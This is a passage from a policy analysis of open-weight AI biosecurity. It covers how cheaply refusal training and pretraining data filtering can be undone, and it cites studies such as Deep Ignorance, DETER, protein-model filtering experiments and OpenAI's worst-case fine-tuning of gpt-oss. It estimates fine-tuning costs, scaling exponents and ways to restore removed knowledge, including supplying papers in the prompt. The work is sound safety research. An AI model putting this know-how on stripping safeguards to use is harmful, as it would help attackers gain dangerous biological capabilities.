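OpenAI's researchers tried both with gpt-oss. For the second, they imagined an attacker with expertise in machine learning, a powerful training system, the ability to collect specialist biology data, and a large computing budget, perhaps more than a million dollars. They assumed this attacker could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. The budget is thousands of times larger than the cost of removing refusals, but it is an assumption about the attacker, not a measured price for any particular improvement. The researchers also noted that a novice would probably lack the expertise to assemble some of the data they used.

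The extra training substantially improved the model's results on many biology tests, though the model still did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. Some of the improvement came from greater ability and some from greater willingness to answer. On one test, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, and the retrained model scored higher than the experts. The gap between those two scores greatly overstates how much biology the model learned. Measuring what the extra training added requires comparing the retrained model with a version that has only stopped refusing.

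A cheap alteration can give most attackers little beyond the abilities the released model already has, so it matters what the developer allowed the model to learn before release.

### Leaving the knowledge out

Developers can filter a model's pretraining data so that an attacker who removes its refusals finds nothing useful behind them. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), from the non-profit research group EleutherAI and the UK government's AI Security Institute, is the most detailed public test of this method on text models. The researchers trained several models from scratch, all with the same design and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained one on an ordinary collection of text and the others on versions of that collection without material on dual-use biology, which is biology that could serve both medicine and weapons.

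The filter first searched every document for terms on a blocklist and kept any document with fewer than two of these terms, which was more than 90% of the collection. The strictest version removed all the rest. A milder version used a small AI model during the last phase of training to read the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones, which cut the share of documents removed in that phase from about 9% to 5%. The whole process took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model. The researchers preferred to remove too much rather than too little, so they also removed many harmless documents.

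Every model trained on the same amount of text, about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The filtered models therefore differed from the unfiltered one only in the content of their training text.

To measure the result, O'Brien and colleagues needed questions related to dangerous knowledge but harmless in themselves. They used an existing set of multiple-choice questions written by specialists, but found that it was easy to beat random guessing without knowing the subject. Always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone, and added a harder test in which the model could not compare the possible answers.

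On the harder test, the filtered models did no better than chance. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of unrelated subjects, common sense and reading comprehension. O'Brien and colleagues caution that removing so much text might have effects that standard tests do not detect.

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the excluded topics by fine-tuning them on text about those topics. The models substantially resisted this fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what the best safeguards added after training could withstand.

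Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia articles did not restore the missing knowledge either, although it quickly undid the safeguards added after training. This suggests that shared copies of modified models are less of a problem for filtering. Someone who removes a model's refusals to write fiction would not restore its missing biology knowledge by accident. An attacker would have to restore it deliberately, or find someone who had done so and was willing to publish the result.

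Filtering training data does not teach a model to behave well. Kawin Ethayarajh, who studies AI at the University of Chicago, told the Financial Times that a filtered model might be too "naive" to notice misuse. O'Brien and colleagues also found that models trained on data without toxic text did not reliably resist harmful fine-tuning. They suspect that filtering works better for scientific knowledge because it is precise and comes from a small share of documents, whereas being rude or obliging does not depend on any particular fact. A developer would therefore want refusal training as well as filtering.

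The experiment used small models that were weaker than the better open models of similar size and had not been trained to follow instructions. It tested knowledge with short questions, which is very different from testing whether a model could guide someone through a project. A more skilful attacker might also have restored the knowledge sooner.

### What 10,000 steps cost

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, used the running times in *Deep Ignorance* to calculate that one full attack of ten thousand steps would need about $50 worth of rented computing power, and in any case less than $100. *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the cost at about $200. The higher figure may cover all four attacks that O'Brien and colleagues ran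 for *Deep Ignorance*, which would together cost about $170 at the rental price that Maiwald and colleagues used.

O'Brien and colleagues accept that their result is modest in absolute terms. Someone with the equipment and skill to fine-tune a model for 100 steps can almost certainly continue for several thousand more at little extra cost. Making a model more than ten times as resistant to fine-tuning therefore adds less than $100 to the cost of undoing its safeguards.

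The researchers think good training data may be the main obstacle. Their fine-tuning data came from a project that had spent more than $200,000 making its datasets and tests, so they suggest an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and substantial expert help to put together suitable data. Their own data was a fairly harmless stand-in, and dangerous material might be harder to collect.

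This argument is plausible but rests on little evidence. The $200,000 paid for documents and test questions, and an attacker would not need the questions. Nobody knows how good the data has to be. A rough collection of published papers might restore most of the missing knowledge, or it might restore very little of what an attacker needs. *Open Technical Problems*, a later paper by O'Brien, Casper and many others, still lists whether data is a meaningful obstacle as an open question.

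Lack of skill is probably a weaker barrier than it was in 2025. Maiwald and colleagues note that some attackers may be unable to fine-tune a language model, but AI agents can increasingly do this kind of engineering. The essay on the Effective Altruism Forum argues that the main constraint for an attacker with a good agent will be money.

### When the user supplies the missing knowledge

An attacker may not need to fine-tune a filtered model. Filtering affects only what the model can recall from training, and a model can also use information that the user puts in the prompt. If the user supplies the relevant text, a capable model can answer questions about a subject it was never trained on.

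O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. The filtered models did well when given the relevant summary. One of the safeguards added after training made models worse at using the summaries, so combining it with filtering worked better than using either alone. But every combination failed when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and gave it the summary.

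How much this weakens filtering depends on what the model adds to the text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a search tool can find the dangerous information, a person could use the tool without the model, so the model may add little. However, a model might explain a difficult paper to someone who could not follow it, or connect information from several papers.

The test was also easy for the model because every question came with the passage that answered it. In real use, somebody has to know what to look for. Human experts search the literature better than beginners, partly because they can tell which results matter. A model that knows no relevant biology may have the same trouble as a beginner, in which case filtering would still reduce its value to a novice. *Open Technical Problems* reports that nobody seems to have tested this directly in large models. It would be one of the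 more useful experiments to run, because almost any serious user of an open-weight model could now connect it to a search tool.

### Why halving the data did not help OpenAI

OpenAI used a milder form of filtering for gpt-oss and found no clear benefit. It used a filter from an earlier model to remove hazardous biosecurity material, and cut the text from several biology-related datasets by about half.

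To measure the effect of the second step, the researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model with similar general abilities that was trained on the full amount of biology text. After they trained both models to stop refusing, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict, so halving the biology text had made no substantial difference.

This does not contradict *Deep Ignorance*. Scientific writing repeats itself so much that training a model on half of the papers on a subject still exposes it to most of the main facts. O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove every document on the excluded topics, even if that meant losing many harmless ones. The OpenAI comparison was also less controlled, because gpt-oss and o4-mini were separate products that may have differed in other ways, while the models in *Deep Ignorance* differed only in their data.

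OpenAI's researchers interpreted their result more hopefully. Halving the biology data did not make the model worse, so they suggested that adding more might not make it much better, and that an attacker might therefore gain little from further training on biology text. That may be true of ordinary biology, but the comparison is weaker evidence about the hazardous material that OpenAI's other filter removed, because it was not designed to test that.

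When a company says "we filtered the training data," it could mean either approach. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed what several leading developers had disclosed about their filtering and found that none gave precise details of what they had removed, how much, or whether it had worked. Without those details, outsiders cannot tell whether removing the safeguard costs $100 or nothing.

### Stronger filters and falling prices

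To improve on filtering, O'Brien and colleagues tried adding documents full of false biology to the training data. They hoped this would make it harder to teach a model correct biology later than filtering alone would. It did not work, and the false documents often raised the models' scores on the test questions, perhaps because they exposed the models to more of the subject.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, had more success by filtering the data and then, at regular intervals during training, pushing the model away from some of the removed material. They used medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Restoring the ability to predict medical text in their largest model, with about one billion parameters, took 20 times as much fine-tuning as it did after filtering alone. The model also lost some knowledge of ordinary biology, though less than it lost of medicine.

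Restoring the ability took about 2 million tokens of fine-tuning instead of 100,000. This 20-fold increase is a large improvement, but both amounts are tiny by current standards. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack for longer, the model lost its advantage on medical questions over one with a more finely targeted filter. Their results justify more work on the problem, but the method is not yet ready to be relied on.

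Any removal cost measured today will also fall. The essay on the Effective Altruism Forum estimates that hardware improvements alone make computing power about 1.4 times cheaper each year, and that better algorithms might bring the yearly improvement to 4.2 times. For a safeguard to cost at least $10,000 to undo three years after release, undoing it on the day of release would have to cost about $27,000 at the slower rate and about $740,000 at the faster one. The faster rate comes from the cost of training models to a given standard, and it may not apply equally to undoing a safeguard. Even at the slower rate, the cost on the day of release would have to be more than 100 times the essay's $200 estimate for *Deep Ignorance*.

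The cost of training an equally useful model from scratch also limits what tamper resistance can achieve, because no sensible attacker would pay more than that to restore a model. That cost is falling too. The true limit is probably lower, because an attacker needs only the part of a general model's knowledge that is relevant to an attack.

Even a cost of $10,000 would deter only some people. The essay acknowledges that anyone who can pay for the laboratory work in an attack may not be put off by that amount. It would matter most to novices without money, and only if nobody had already published a copy of the model with its safeguards undone.

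### Controlling the excluded data

An attacker who wants to restore filtered knowledge to a model needs computing power, skill and data. Computing power is cheap, and AI agents can provide more and more of the skill, but scientists and governments might still be able to make the data harder to get.

Suppose the fine-tuning costs $100 and an attacker can download suitable data for free. The filter then adds about $100 to the cost of the attack. If the attacker instead needs a specialist to spend six months collecting and checking the data, the filter also adds those six months of work. The attacker would also have to find a specialist willing to help, which risks discovery.

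Restricting access to sensitive data and filtering it out of training depend on each other. Restricting the data would do little if popular models had already learned from it, because an attacker could get the knowledge from a model instead. Filtering is also of little use if anyone can download what the filter removed. A developer that filters its training data also produces a collection of the most sensitive documents. O'Brien and colleagues published their models and code but decided not to publish their collection.

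Controlling access to data is likely to matter more for biological AI models than for text models. Written knowledge is spread across journals, textbooks and websites in many languages, and no authority could withdraw it all. Scientists usually keep the data for biological models in organised databases, which could have access rules. Maiwald and colleagues recovered much of the ability that filtering had kept out of biological AI models, but they had access to the excluded data.

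In August 2026, RAND proposed controls on access as part of a wider biosecurity strategy. Guerra told Axios (*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026) that drug and biotechnology companies already keep much of their data private. She was more concerned about the biological data and tools that universities and research institutes share openly.

Scientists already accept similar controls on certain collections of human genomes. Researchers have to apply for access because the data could reveal private information about the people it came from. Guerra gives this as evidence that controlled access need not prevent legitimate research. The people running a similar system for dangerous biological data would have to decide who counts as a legitimate user, and they could easily exclude capable scientists at small or poorly funded institutions. The system would also slow some work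 on vaccines and treatments.

The main limitation is that data has to be controlled before it is published. Scientists have shared biological data freely for decades, for good reasons, and people around the world have copies of it. New rules could protect new data, such as future experiments on what makes a pathogen more dangerous, but they could not withdraw older data or the models already trained on it.

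## How model size changes the cost of removal and the danger

The estimate of about $50 to undo the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* is for a model with 6.9 billion parameters, while the largest open-weight models have more than a trillion. Larger models usually contain more knowledge, so an attacker gains more by removing their safeguards, but retraining them also takes more computing power. If the cost of retraining rises fast enough with size, the most capable open-weight models could also be the best protected.

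### The safety gap

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), at the research organisation FAR.AI, measured how the danger grows. They estimated how useful a model would be to a malicious person by multiplying two percentages. One is the model's score on multiple-choice questions that are related to biological weapons but mostly harmless in themselves. The other is how often the model complies with openly harmful requests about biology. The "safety gap" is the amount by which this product rises when someone removes the safeguards:

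safety gap = (knowledge × compliance, after removal) − (knowledge × compliance, before removal)

The tests covered five models from Meta's Llama 3 family, with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. The knowledge score rose with size from about 55% to about 85%, and removing the safeguards hardly changed it. The released models typically complied with fewer than 5% of the harmful requests, while the altered ones complied with up to 95%. The released 70-billion-parameter model was an exception and complied much more often than the other released models.

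Suppose the smallest and largest models both went from 5% compliance to 95%. The smallest model's product would rise from 0.03 to 0.52, and the largest model's from 0.04 to 0.81. The gap would be about 1.6 times as wide in the largest model, entirely because it has more knowledge. Dombrowski and colleagues found the same pattern in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models.

These scores probably understate the difference in knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the same set of biology questions, so a model that scores 55% may have very little knowledge of biology.

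On the other hand, the safety gap may exaggerate the danger. It combines results from two sets of questions, and a model that does well on the harmless set might answer the harmful set poorly. Nobody has published a test that measures both at once, partly because its answer key would be dangerous. The safety gap is also not a measure of uplift, because it doesn't test whether a person could act on the answers.

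For most of the released Llama models, the product of knowledge and compliance stayed below 0.05 at every size. This reveals a problem with how developers test their models, because a developer that tested only the released versions would have seen almost no increase in danger between a model that fits on a phone and one that needs a rack of specialised chips.

Removing safeguards also did not degrade large models more than small ones. One method lowered the Llama models' scores on harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller drops in larger models. Another did almost no damage at any size. These results are more worrying than those for Kimi K2, which often performed worse after alteration, and they suggest that developers should not count on a model's size to make its performance suffer when safeguards are removed.

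Refusal training is cheap to undo even in large models. In 2023, removing the refusals of a 70-billion-parameter model cost less than $200. If that cost rose in proportion to size, it would still be under $3,000 for a trillion-parameter model. Pretraining data filtering is more likely to benefit from size, because an attacker has to teach the model something it never learned.

### Filtering protein models of five sizes

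In October 2026, Maiwald and colleagues, from Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute, SecureBio and elsewhere, studied how model size affects filtering. They used protein language models, a type of biological AI model that learns by guessing hidden amino acids in the chains that form proteins. They trained models from scratch at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with the same basic design and amount of training data.

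The study compared models trained on unfiltered data with models trained on data passed through one of four increasingly broad filters. The narrowest removed proteins from the families of viruses that infect humans, about 0.1% of the data. The second also removed proteins from viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and the third removed proteins from all viruses. The widest also removed similar proteins from other organisms, bringing the total to nearly 5% of the data.

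Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and had little effect on predictions for other proteins. The loss on viral proteins grew with model size. On a test of predicting how mutations change viral proteins, where a score of 1 means perfect agreement with laboratory results, the unfiltered models' score rose by 0.196 from the smallest model to the largest. The score of models trained without any viral proteins rose by 0.071, about a third as much. On other proteins, the filtered models gained practically as much from being larger as the unfiltered ones did. Filtering made no clear difference on the viral test in the three smallest sizes, because even the unfiltered models had learned too little for filtering to remove much.

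Text models behave similarly. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Filtering became more effective as the models grew. Removing individual medical words and phrases from the training data made the largest model only as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about 7,000 times less computing power. Removing whole documents had the same effect as using about 30 times less computing power.

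These results concern models that nobody has tried to retrain. When Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered protein models on the missing proteins, they recovered almost all of the lost performance at every size. The most expensive recovery, of the 3-billion-parameter model's ability to predict hidden amino acids, took 12 to 20 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip, or $47 to $79 at $4 an hour.

The price doesn't include finding and preparing the data, most of which is public. The researchers tried only one kind of attack and say cheaper ones may exist.

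### Why larger models needed more data to recover

Maiwald and colleagues had expected larger models to need less data to recover, since larger models generally learn more from each example. Their larger models did learn faster, but filtering had also left them with more to relearn, because a large unfiltered model learns so much from viral proteins.

For example, suppose a small model has lost 1 point on a test and regains 1 point a day, while a large model has lost 6 points and regains 3 a day. The small model recovers in one day and the large one in two, even though the large one regains points three times as fast.

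This explanation depends on what counts as recovery. The researchers counted a filtered model as recovered when it did as well as an unfiltered model of the same size, so larger models had a higher target. An attacker might need only a fixed level of ability, and the larger protein models started closer to any such level because they predicted viral proteins better than the smaller ones even after filtering. That attacker might need less data with a large filtered model than with a small one, though each piece of data would take more compute to process.

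### Estimating the cost for much larger models

A simple formula can turn such measurements into an estimate for larger models:

C = C₀ × (N/N₀)^k

C₀ is the known cost of undoing the safeguard in a model with N₀ parameters, and C is the estimated cost for a model with N parameters. The exponent k determines how steeply the cost rises with size. Undoing the safeguard in a model ten times larger costs ten times as much if k is 1, and about 32 times as much if k is 1.5.

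The computing power needed to process one piece of data is roughly proportional to a model's number of parameters, so a k of 1 means that large and small models need about the same amount of data to recover. Larger models need more data than smaller ones if k is above 1, and less if it is below 1.

Maiwald and colleagues did not report k, but their measurements allow a rough estimate. They checked the models only at intervals during fine-tuning, so each result is a range. For predicting hidden amino acids, the table gives their computing figures in exaFLOPs (one exaFLOP is a billion billion arithmetic operations), the cost in dollars at their rate, and the k implied by each increase in model size.

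| Parameters | Computing power to recover (exaFLOPs) | Approximate cost | k, compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | $1–1.50 | |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | $14–15 | 1.5–1.9 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | $47–79 | 0.7–1.2 |

The computing power needed for removal rose steeply in the first step up in model size and much less in the second, from 650 million to 3 billion parameters. In that second step, the computing power per piece of data rose by a factor of 4.1 and the total by a factor of 3 to 6. The largest model may therefore have needed anywhere from about a quarter less data than the next largest to 40% more. The claim that larger models need more data to recover is well supported up to 650 million parameters and uncertain after that. On the mutation test, the second step gives a k between 0.9 and 1.6, which is inconclusive.

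Rathi and Radford's results and those of Maiwald and colleagues are both compatible with a k of 1.5, although they show opposite trends. As models grew, undoing the filter took a smaller share of the computing power used for the original training in Rathi and Radford's text models, but a larger share in Maiwald and colleagues' protein models. Rathi and Radford gave larger models more text, so a model ten times larger took roughly 100 times as much computing power to train. Maiwald and colleagues kept the amount of data fixed, so a model ten times larger took only about ten times as much. If undoing the filter on the larger model took 30 times as much computing power in both cases, the share would fall by more than two-thirds in the text models and triple in the protein models.

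Glarou and Jaggi provide a more direct comparison, because they counted how much text their models needed to recover from filtering. A model with 113 million parameters needed about 130,000 tokens of medical text, and a model with about a billion needed 100,000. That implies a k of about 0.9, so plain filtering did not become harder to undo as it did in the smaller protein models. When Glarou and Jaggi also pushed the models away from medical knowledge during training, the amount rose from 390,000 tokens for the smaller model to 2.1 million for the larger one, which implies a k of about 1.8. They used a gentler setting for the larger model, so the second k is approximate. Still, k seems to depend on the safeguard as well as on the type of model.

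Starting from $50 at 6.9 billion parameters, the formula gives about $7,200 for a trillion-parameter model if k is 1, and about $87,000 if k is 1.5. The full range of k from the protein models, 0.7 to 1.9, gives $1,600 to $640,000. The uncertainty about k affects the estimate far more than whether the original attack cost $50 or $200.

### Why the protein results may not apply to text models

Even the range of $1,600 to $640,000 may be too narrow. A trillion-parameter text model is more than 300 times the size of the largest protein model, and k had already changed from one step to the next. The researchers also trained only one model of each kind at each size, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

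Protein models may also be worse than text models at filling gaps from related knowledge. At 650 million parameters, filtering out some virus families had little effect on predictions for the rest, so knowledge of one family apparently contributes little to knowledge of another. Text about medicine, chemistry and ordinary laboratory work has much more in common with the material a developer would filter out, so a large text model might work out some of what is missing. It would then need less retraining, and k would be lower.

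The estimate could be off in the other direction because Maiwald and colleagues stopped training after 150,000 steps, while the models whose design they copied were trained for 500,000. At that point, the effect of filtering on the two largest sizes was still growing. Filtering would probably have had a larger effect on fully trained models, which might then have been harder to restore.

Parameter counts also no longer reflect computing costs very well, because many of the largest open-weight models use only a small part of their network for each token. Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters but uses about 32 billion at a time. If cost scales with the parameters in use, a k of 1 gives about $230 instead of $7,200. The true cost would be higher than $230, because an attacker still needs enough hardware to hold the whole model, and this kind of model is harder to train efficiently. But $7,200 could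 easily be several times too high.

The starting figure of $50 is also in dispute. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that a model can lack certain knowledge and still learn it quickly. Different sets of weights can produce the same answers but respond differently to further training. According to the paper, the resistance that O'Brien and colleagues measured came from the particular form of their model's weights, and someone could cheaply give an unfiltered model the same apparent resistance. If that is right, filtering may add almost nothing to the cost of retraining, and multiplying $50 by any power of model size would be meaningless.

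The calculation is therefore more useful for working out how large k would have to be for model size to offer real protection, and the $7,200 and $87,000 figures should not be treated as forecasts.

### How long the cost would last

Because computing power gets cheaper, keeping the cost of removal above $10,000 for three years requires a starting cost of about $27,000 if costs fall by a factor of 1.4 each year, or about $740,000 if they fall by a factor of 4.2. The next table applies those rates to a trillion-parameter model, again starting from a cost of $50 for a 6.9-billion-parameter model.

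| k | Cost on release | After three years at 1.4 times a year | After three years at 4.2 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | $1,600 | $590 | $22 |
| 1.0 | $7,200 | $2,600 | $98 |
| 1.5 | $87,000 | $32,000 | $1,200 |
| 1.9 | $640,000 | $230,000 | $8,600 |

For the barrier to last, k would have to be at least 1.3 at the slower rate and slightly above 1.9, the top of the range from the protein models, at the faster rate. A 70-billion-parameter model would need a k of about 2.7 even at the slower rate, well above any value in these studies. Size will therefore protect only the very largest open-weight models, if it protects any.

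A better safeguard could make up for a low k by raising the starting cost. If undoing the filtering of a 6.9-billion-parameter model cost $5,000 instead of $50, a hundredfold improvement, undoing it in a trillion-parameter model would cost about $720,000 at a k of 1. The safeguard would then last almost three years even at the faster rate. Glarou and Jaggi achieved a 20-fold improvement in a small model, which suggests that such gains are possible, but their models started from a much lower base than the one in *Deep Ignorance*.

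### The cost of starting again

If an attacker has the data and skill to train a model, even a perfect safeguard can't add more to their costs than the price of training an equivalent model from scratch. For the largest text models, that price is still so high that the limit makes no practical difference. For protein models, it is surprisingly low. At the rates Maiwald and colleagues used, training their 3-billion-parameter model from scratch would cost roughly $19,000 in computing power. The filter they tested added less than half of one percent of that amount to an attacker's costs.

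This limit is falling too. If training a model costs $10 million today, training an equally good one in five years would cost about $1.9 million at the slower rate of decline and less than $8,000 at the faster one. Five years is a long time to assume that algorithms will keep improving at the same pace, but the gap between those two figures shows how much the future cost depends on the rate.

Most biological AI models are much smaller than the leading text models, so they benefit least from any protection that comes with size. They are also cheaper to retrain and replace, which is another reason to restrict their data rather than wait for filtering to improve with scale.

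### The cost of running a large model

Larger models also cost more to use. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up about 1,000 gigabytes of memory. A standard H100 chip has 80 gigabytes, so the model needs at least 13 of them. At $4 an hour per chip, 100 hours of private use would cost about $5,200. Compressing the parameters further could roughly halve the cost, usually with some loss of quality.

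Hardware was an obstacle even for professional researchers. Dombrowski and colleagues had a machine with eight H100 chips, but their standard software could not alter the 405-billion-parameter Llama model on it, so they had to write a separate program for that model.

An attacker who gets a shared copy of an altered model still has to pay to run it, and renting the chips means dealing with a company that keeps customer records. These obstacles could discourage a novice more than the cost of removing the safeguards does, unless someone sells access to the altered model and spreads the cost of the chips over many customers.

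A cost of a few thousand dollars could make a smaller, less capable model more attractive to someone acting alone with little money.

### Small models catch up

Small models may soon be as capable as today's large ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, found in 2025 that a single gaming graphics card costing less than $2,500 could run models as good as the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. The comparison included hosted models as well as large open-weight ones.

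Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 72 billion parameters, is an older example. According to SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, it performed nearly as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o at about a sixth of the size of the largest Llama 3.1 model. Developers improve smaller models by training them on more and better data, and often by using larger models to help teach them.

Some people expect the trend to continue. In a 2026 conference talk described by AI Engineer (2026), Ahmad Osman predicted that by about late 2027, a model running on a single gaming card with 32 gigabytes of memory would match GLM 5.2, one of the largest open-weight models. He called this conservative, but it is one speaker's forecast and does not establish that the same would hold for biology.

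Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular tests, so the delay in real use may be somewhat longer than the tests suggest. Biology could also be harder to fit into a small model than general reasoning, because a small model has less room for obscure facts. Within the Llama family, the larger models contained considerably more biology knowledge.

Small models would undermine a safeguard that depends on size even if they took two years to match large ones. Epoch AI counts models of up to about 40 billion parameters as fitting on a gaming card. With a k of 1.5, the formula gives a removal cost of $87,000 for a trillion-parameter model and about $700 for one with 40 billion. If the small model reaches the same level of biological ability a year or two later, the cost of getting that ability falls by more than 99%, even if computing power has not become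 cheaper. The user can also run the model at home instead of renting 13 specialised chips.

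## Other AI models as a substitute

An attacker can avoid one model's safeguards by using another model that gives the same help without them. In the formula, access to the other model raises q, the chance of success with the best fallback. Once q reaches p, a restriction prevents nothing. The fallback might be a hosted model that rarely refuses, an open-weight model, or a biological AI model that never had safeguards.

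Companies sometimes make this argument about their own products. In June 2026 Anthropic switched off two of its models worldwide because it could not practically enforce an export-control order that restricted access by nationality. The Next Web reports that the company called the order disproportionate and said the capability behind it was widely available from other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. This argument depends on evidence that the alternatives are equally capable, and there is little such evidence for biology.

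### The open-weight lag

The open-weight lag is how long it takes an open-weight model to match a hosted model's capability. Epoch AI estimates it with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. In May 2026, it found that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best hosted ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index. Its earlier estimate was an average of three months, or about 7 points.

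Open-weight models may lag behind hosted ones by slightly more than four months. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, and Google's hosted Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score five months earlier. Epoch AI also compares the 8-point gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

Other tests give longer lags. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. CAISI measured one model, while Epoch AI averaged across the best open-weight models available. CAISI also keeps at least one of its tests private, so developers cannot tune their models to it.

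UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, estimates a lag of four to seven months, but only for cyber tasks, which involve breaking into computer systems. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a more recent estimate of six to seven months for cyber tasks. It also lists a lag of about seven months in reasoning about how to assemble IKEA furniture.

Developers can also train open-weight models on the outputs of restricted ones, so a restricted model may help its open competitors to catch up.

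None of these lags comes from tests of biology alone. If the lag in biology were also about four months, an attacker refused by a hosted model could get the same help from an open-weight model about four months later. How much such a short delay helps depends on what defenders do with it.

### What is known about biology

The British and American institutes' joint assessment of Moonshot's newest model, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), covers only cyber capabilities. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro includes some biology, in a set of olympiad problems and research-level questions that also covers physics and chemistry. A good score on that set shows that a model knows science, but it is little evidence of whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

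SecureBio publishes biology scores for models from nine companies, covering more than three years and over a dozen measures. It reports that the leading models score higher than human experts and are still improving. Open-weight models that trail the leaders by less than a year may also score higher than the experts, but this is a guess based on the models' general ability.

A model's general ability can be a poor guide to its ability in biology. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss scores slightly lower on Epoch AI's index than the May 2025 version of DeepSeek R1, but it did clearly better than R1 on one of OpenAI's biology tests, even before any extra training. A lag measured across all subjects could therefore overstate or understate the lag in biology.

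### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* still has the most detailed public comparison of open-weight models in biology. OpenAI published the paper in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss. Its researchers wanted to know how dangerous a capable attacker could make the model, and how much this would add to what attackers could already get.

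Researchers simulated an expert attacker with perhaps more than a million dollars for computing. They trained an AI model to stop refusing requests, search the web more effectively and answer biology questions better.

They compared the result with those from three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. To see what web search might add to an open-weight model, they also tested a commercial research product that appeared to run on R1.

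The hosted model in the comparison was a version of OpenAI's own o3 that did not refuse requests. It stood in for what an attacker might get from o3 by evading its safeguards or splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking parts. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold in biology, which a model reaches if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

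| Test | Retrained gpt-oss against o3 | Retrained gpt-oss against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Finding mistakes in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about the stages of a biological attack | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better than all three |
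| Four SecureBio tests, on average | About the same | About 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web search |

SecureBio finished its analysis before Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out, so the last row leaves them out.

OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available, but would not substantially advance the frontier. This conclusion contributed to its decision to release the model.

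The conclusion is weakest for the test on unpublished protocols. PhD biologists supplied 52 procedures that they had used themselves and that nobody could find online. For each question, they introduced a mistake into a step and described the result of the experiment, and the model had to work out what had gone wrong. A model cannot answer these questions by remembering a web page, and they are closer than most test questions to the problems a novice would meet in a laboratory. gpt-oss also beat the other open-weight models most clearly on this test.

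The comparison is also flawed, as OpenAI's researchers acknowledged, because they retrained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible but did not do the same to competing open-weight models. An attacker with a million dollars could have improved DeepSeek R1 as well, and R1 might then have matched the retrained gpt-oss.

If anything, this makes the estimate of the added risk too high, so it does not undermine the decision to release. But it also means the researchers underestimated the danger from models that anyone could already download. A fairer test would retrain every model in the same way, which OpenAI said it lacked the capacity to do.

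Comparing the models as released avoids that flaw. Without web search, at least one other open-weight model usually scored about as well as the ordinary version of gpt-oss, or better. This comparison is more relevant to an attacker without a million dollars, although gpt-oss's refusals lowered its score on the questions about attacks.

The margins of error on some of OpenAI's tests were several percentage points wide, so a small difference between two models could be due to chance. Scores also leave out things an attacker would care about, such as how often a model invents facts and how easy it is to retrain. The researchers did not try restoring the documents that OpenAI had filtered out of gpt-oss's training data, which might have improved the model further.

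The SecureBio results give a very rough idea of how far open-weight models lagged behind closed ones in biology at the time. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 and gpt-oss less than four months later. After expensive retraining, gpt-oss did about as well as o3 on those four tests. An attacker who could not afford the retraining would have had to wait longer for an open-weight model that did as well.

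### How far models have moved since

The models in OpenAI's comparison are now well behind the best that anyone can download. The table gives scores on Epoch AI's index for the models in the comparison and some later ones.

| Model | Access | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Hosted | April 2025 | 147.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 (updated version) | Open-weight | May 2025 | 142.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Open-weight | August 2025 | 140.8 |
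| GPT-5 | Hosted | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open-weight | April 2026 | 151.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | Hosted | April 2026 | 159.4 |

Kimi K2.6 scores about 11 points above gpt-oss and 4 above o3, which OpenAI used as its benchmark for acceptable risk. It also scores slightly above GPT-5, though the margins of error overlap. OpenAI put extra biology safeguards on a version of GPT-5 as a precaution. If Kimi K2.6 is as good at biology as its general score suggests, anyone can now download a model comparable to one that OpenAI thought needed those safeguards a year ago. Moonshot has since released the more capable Kimi K3.

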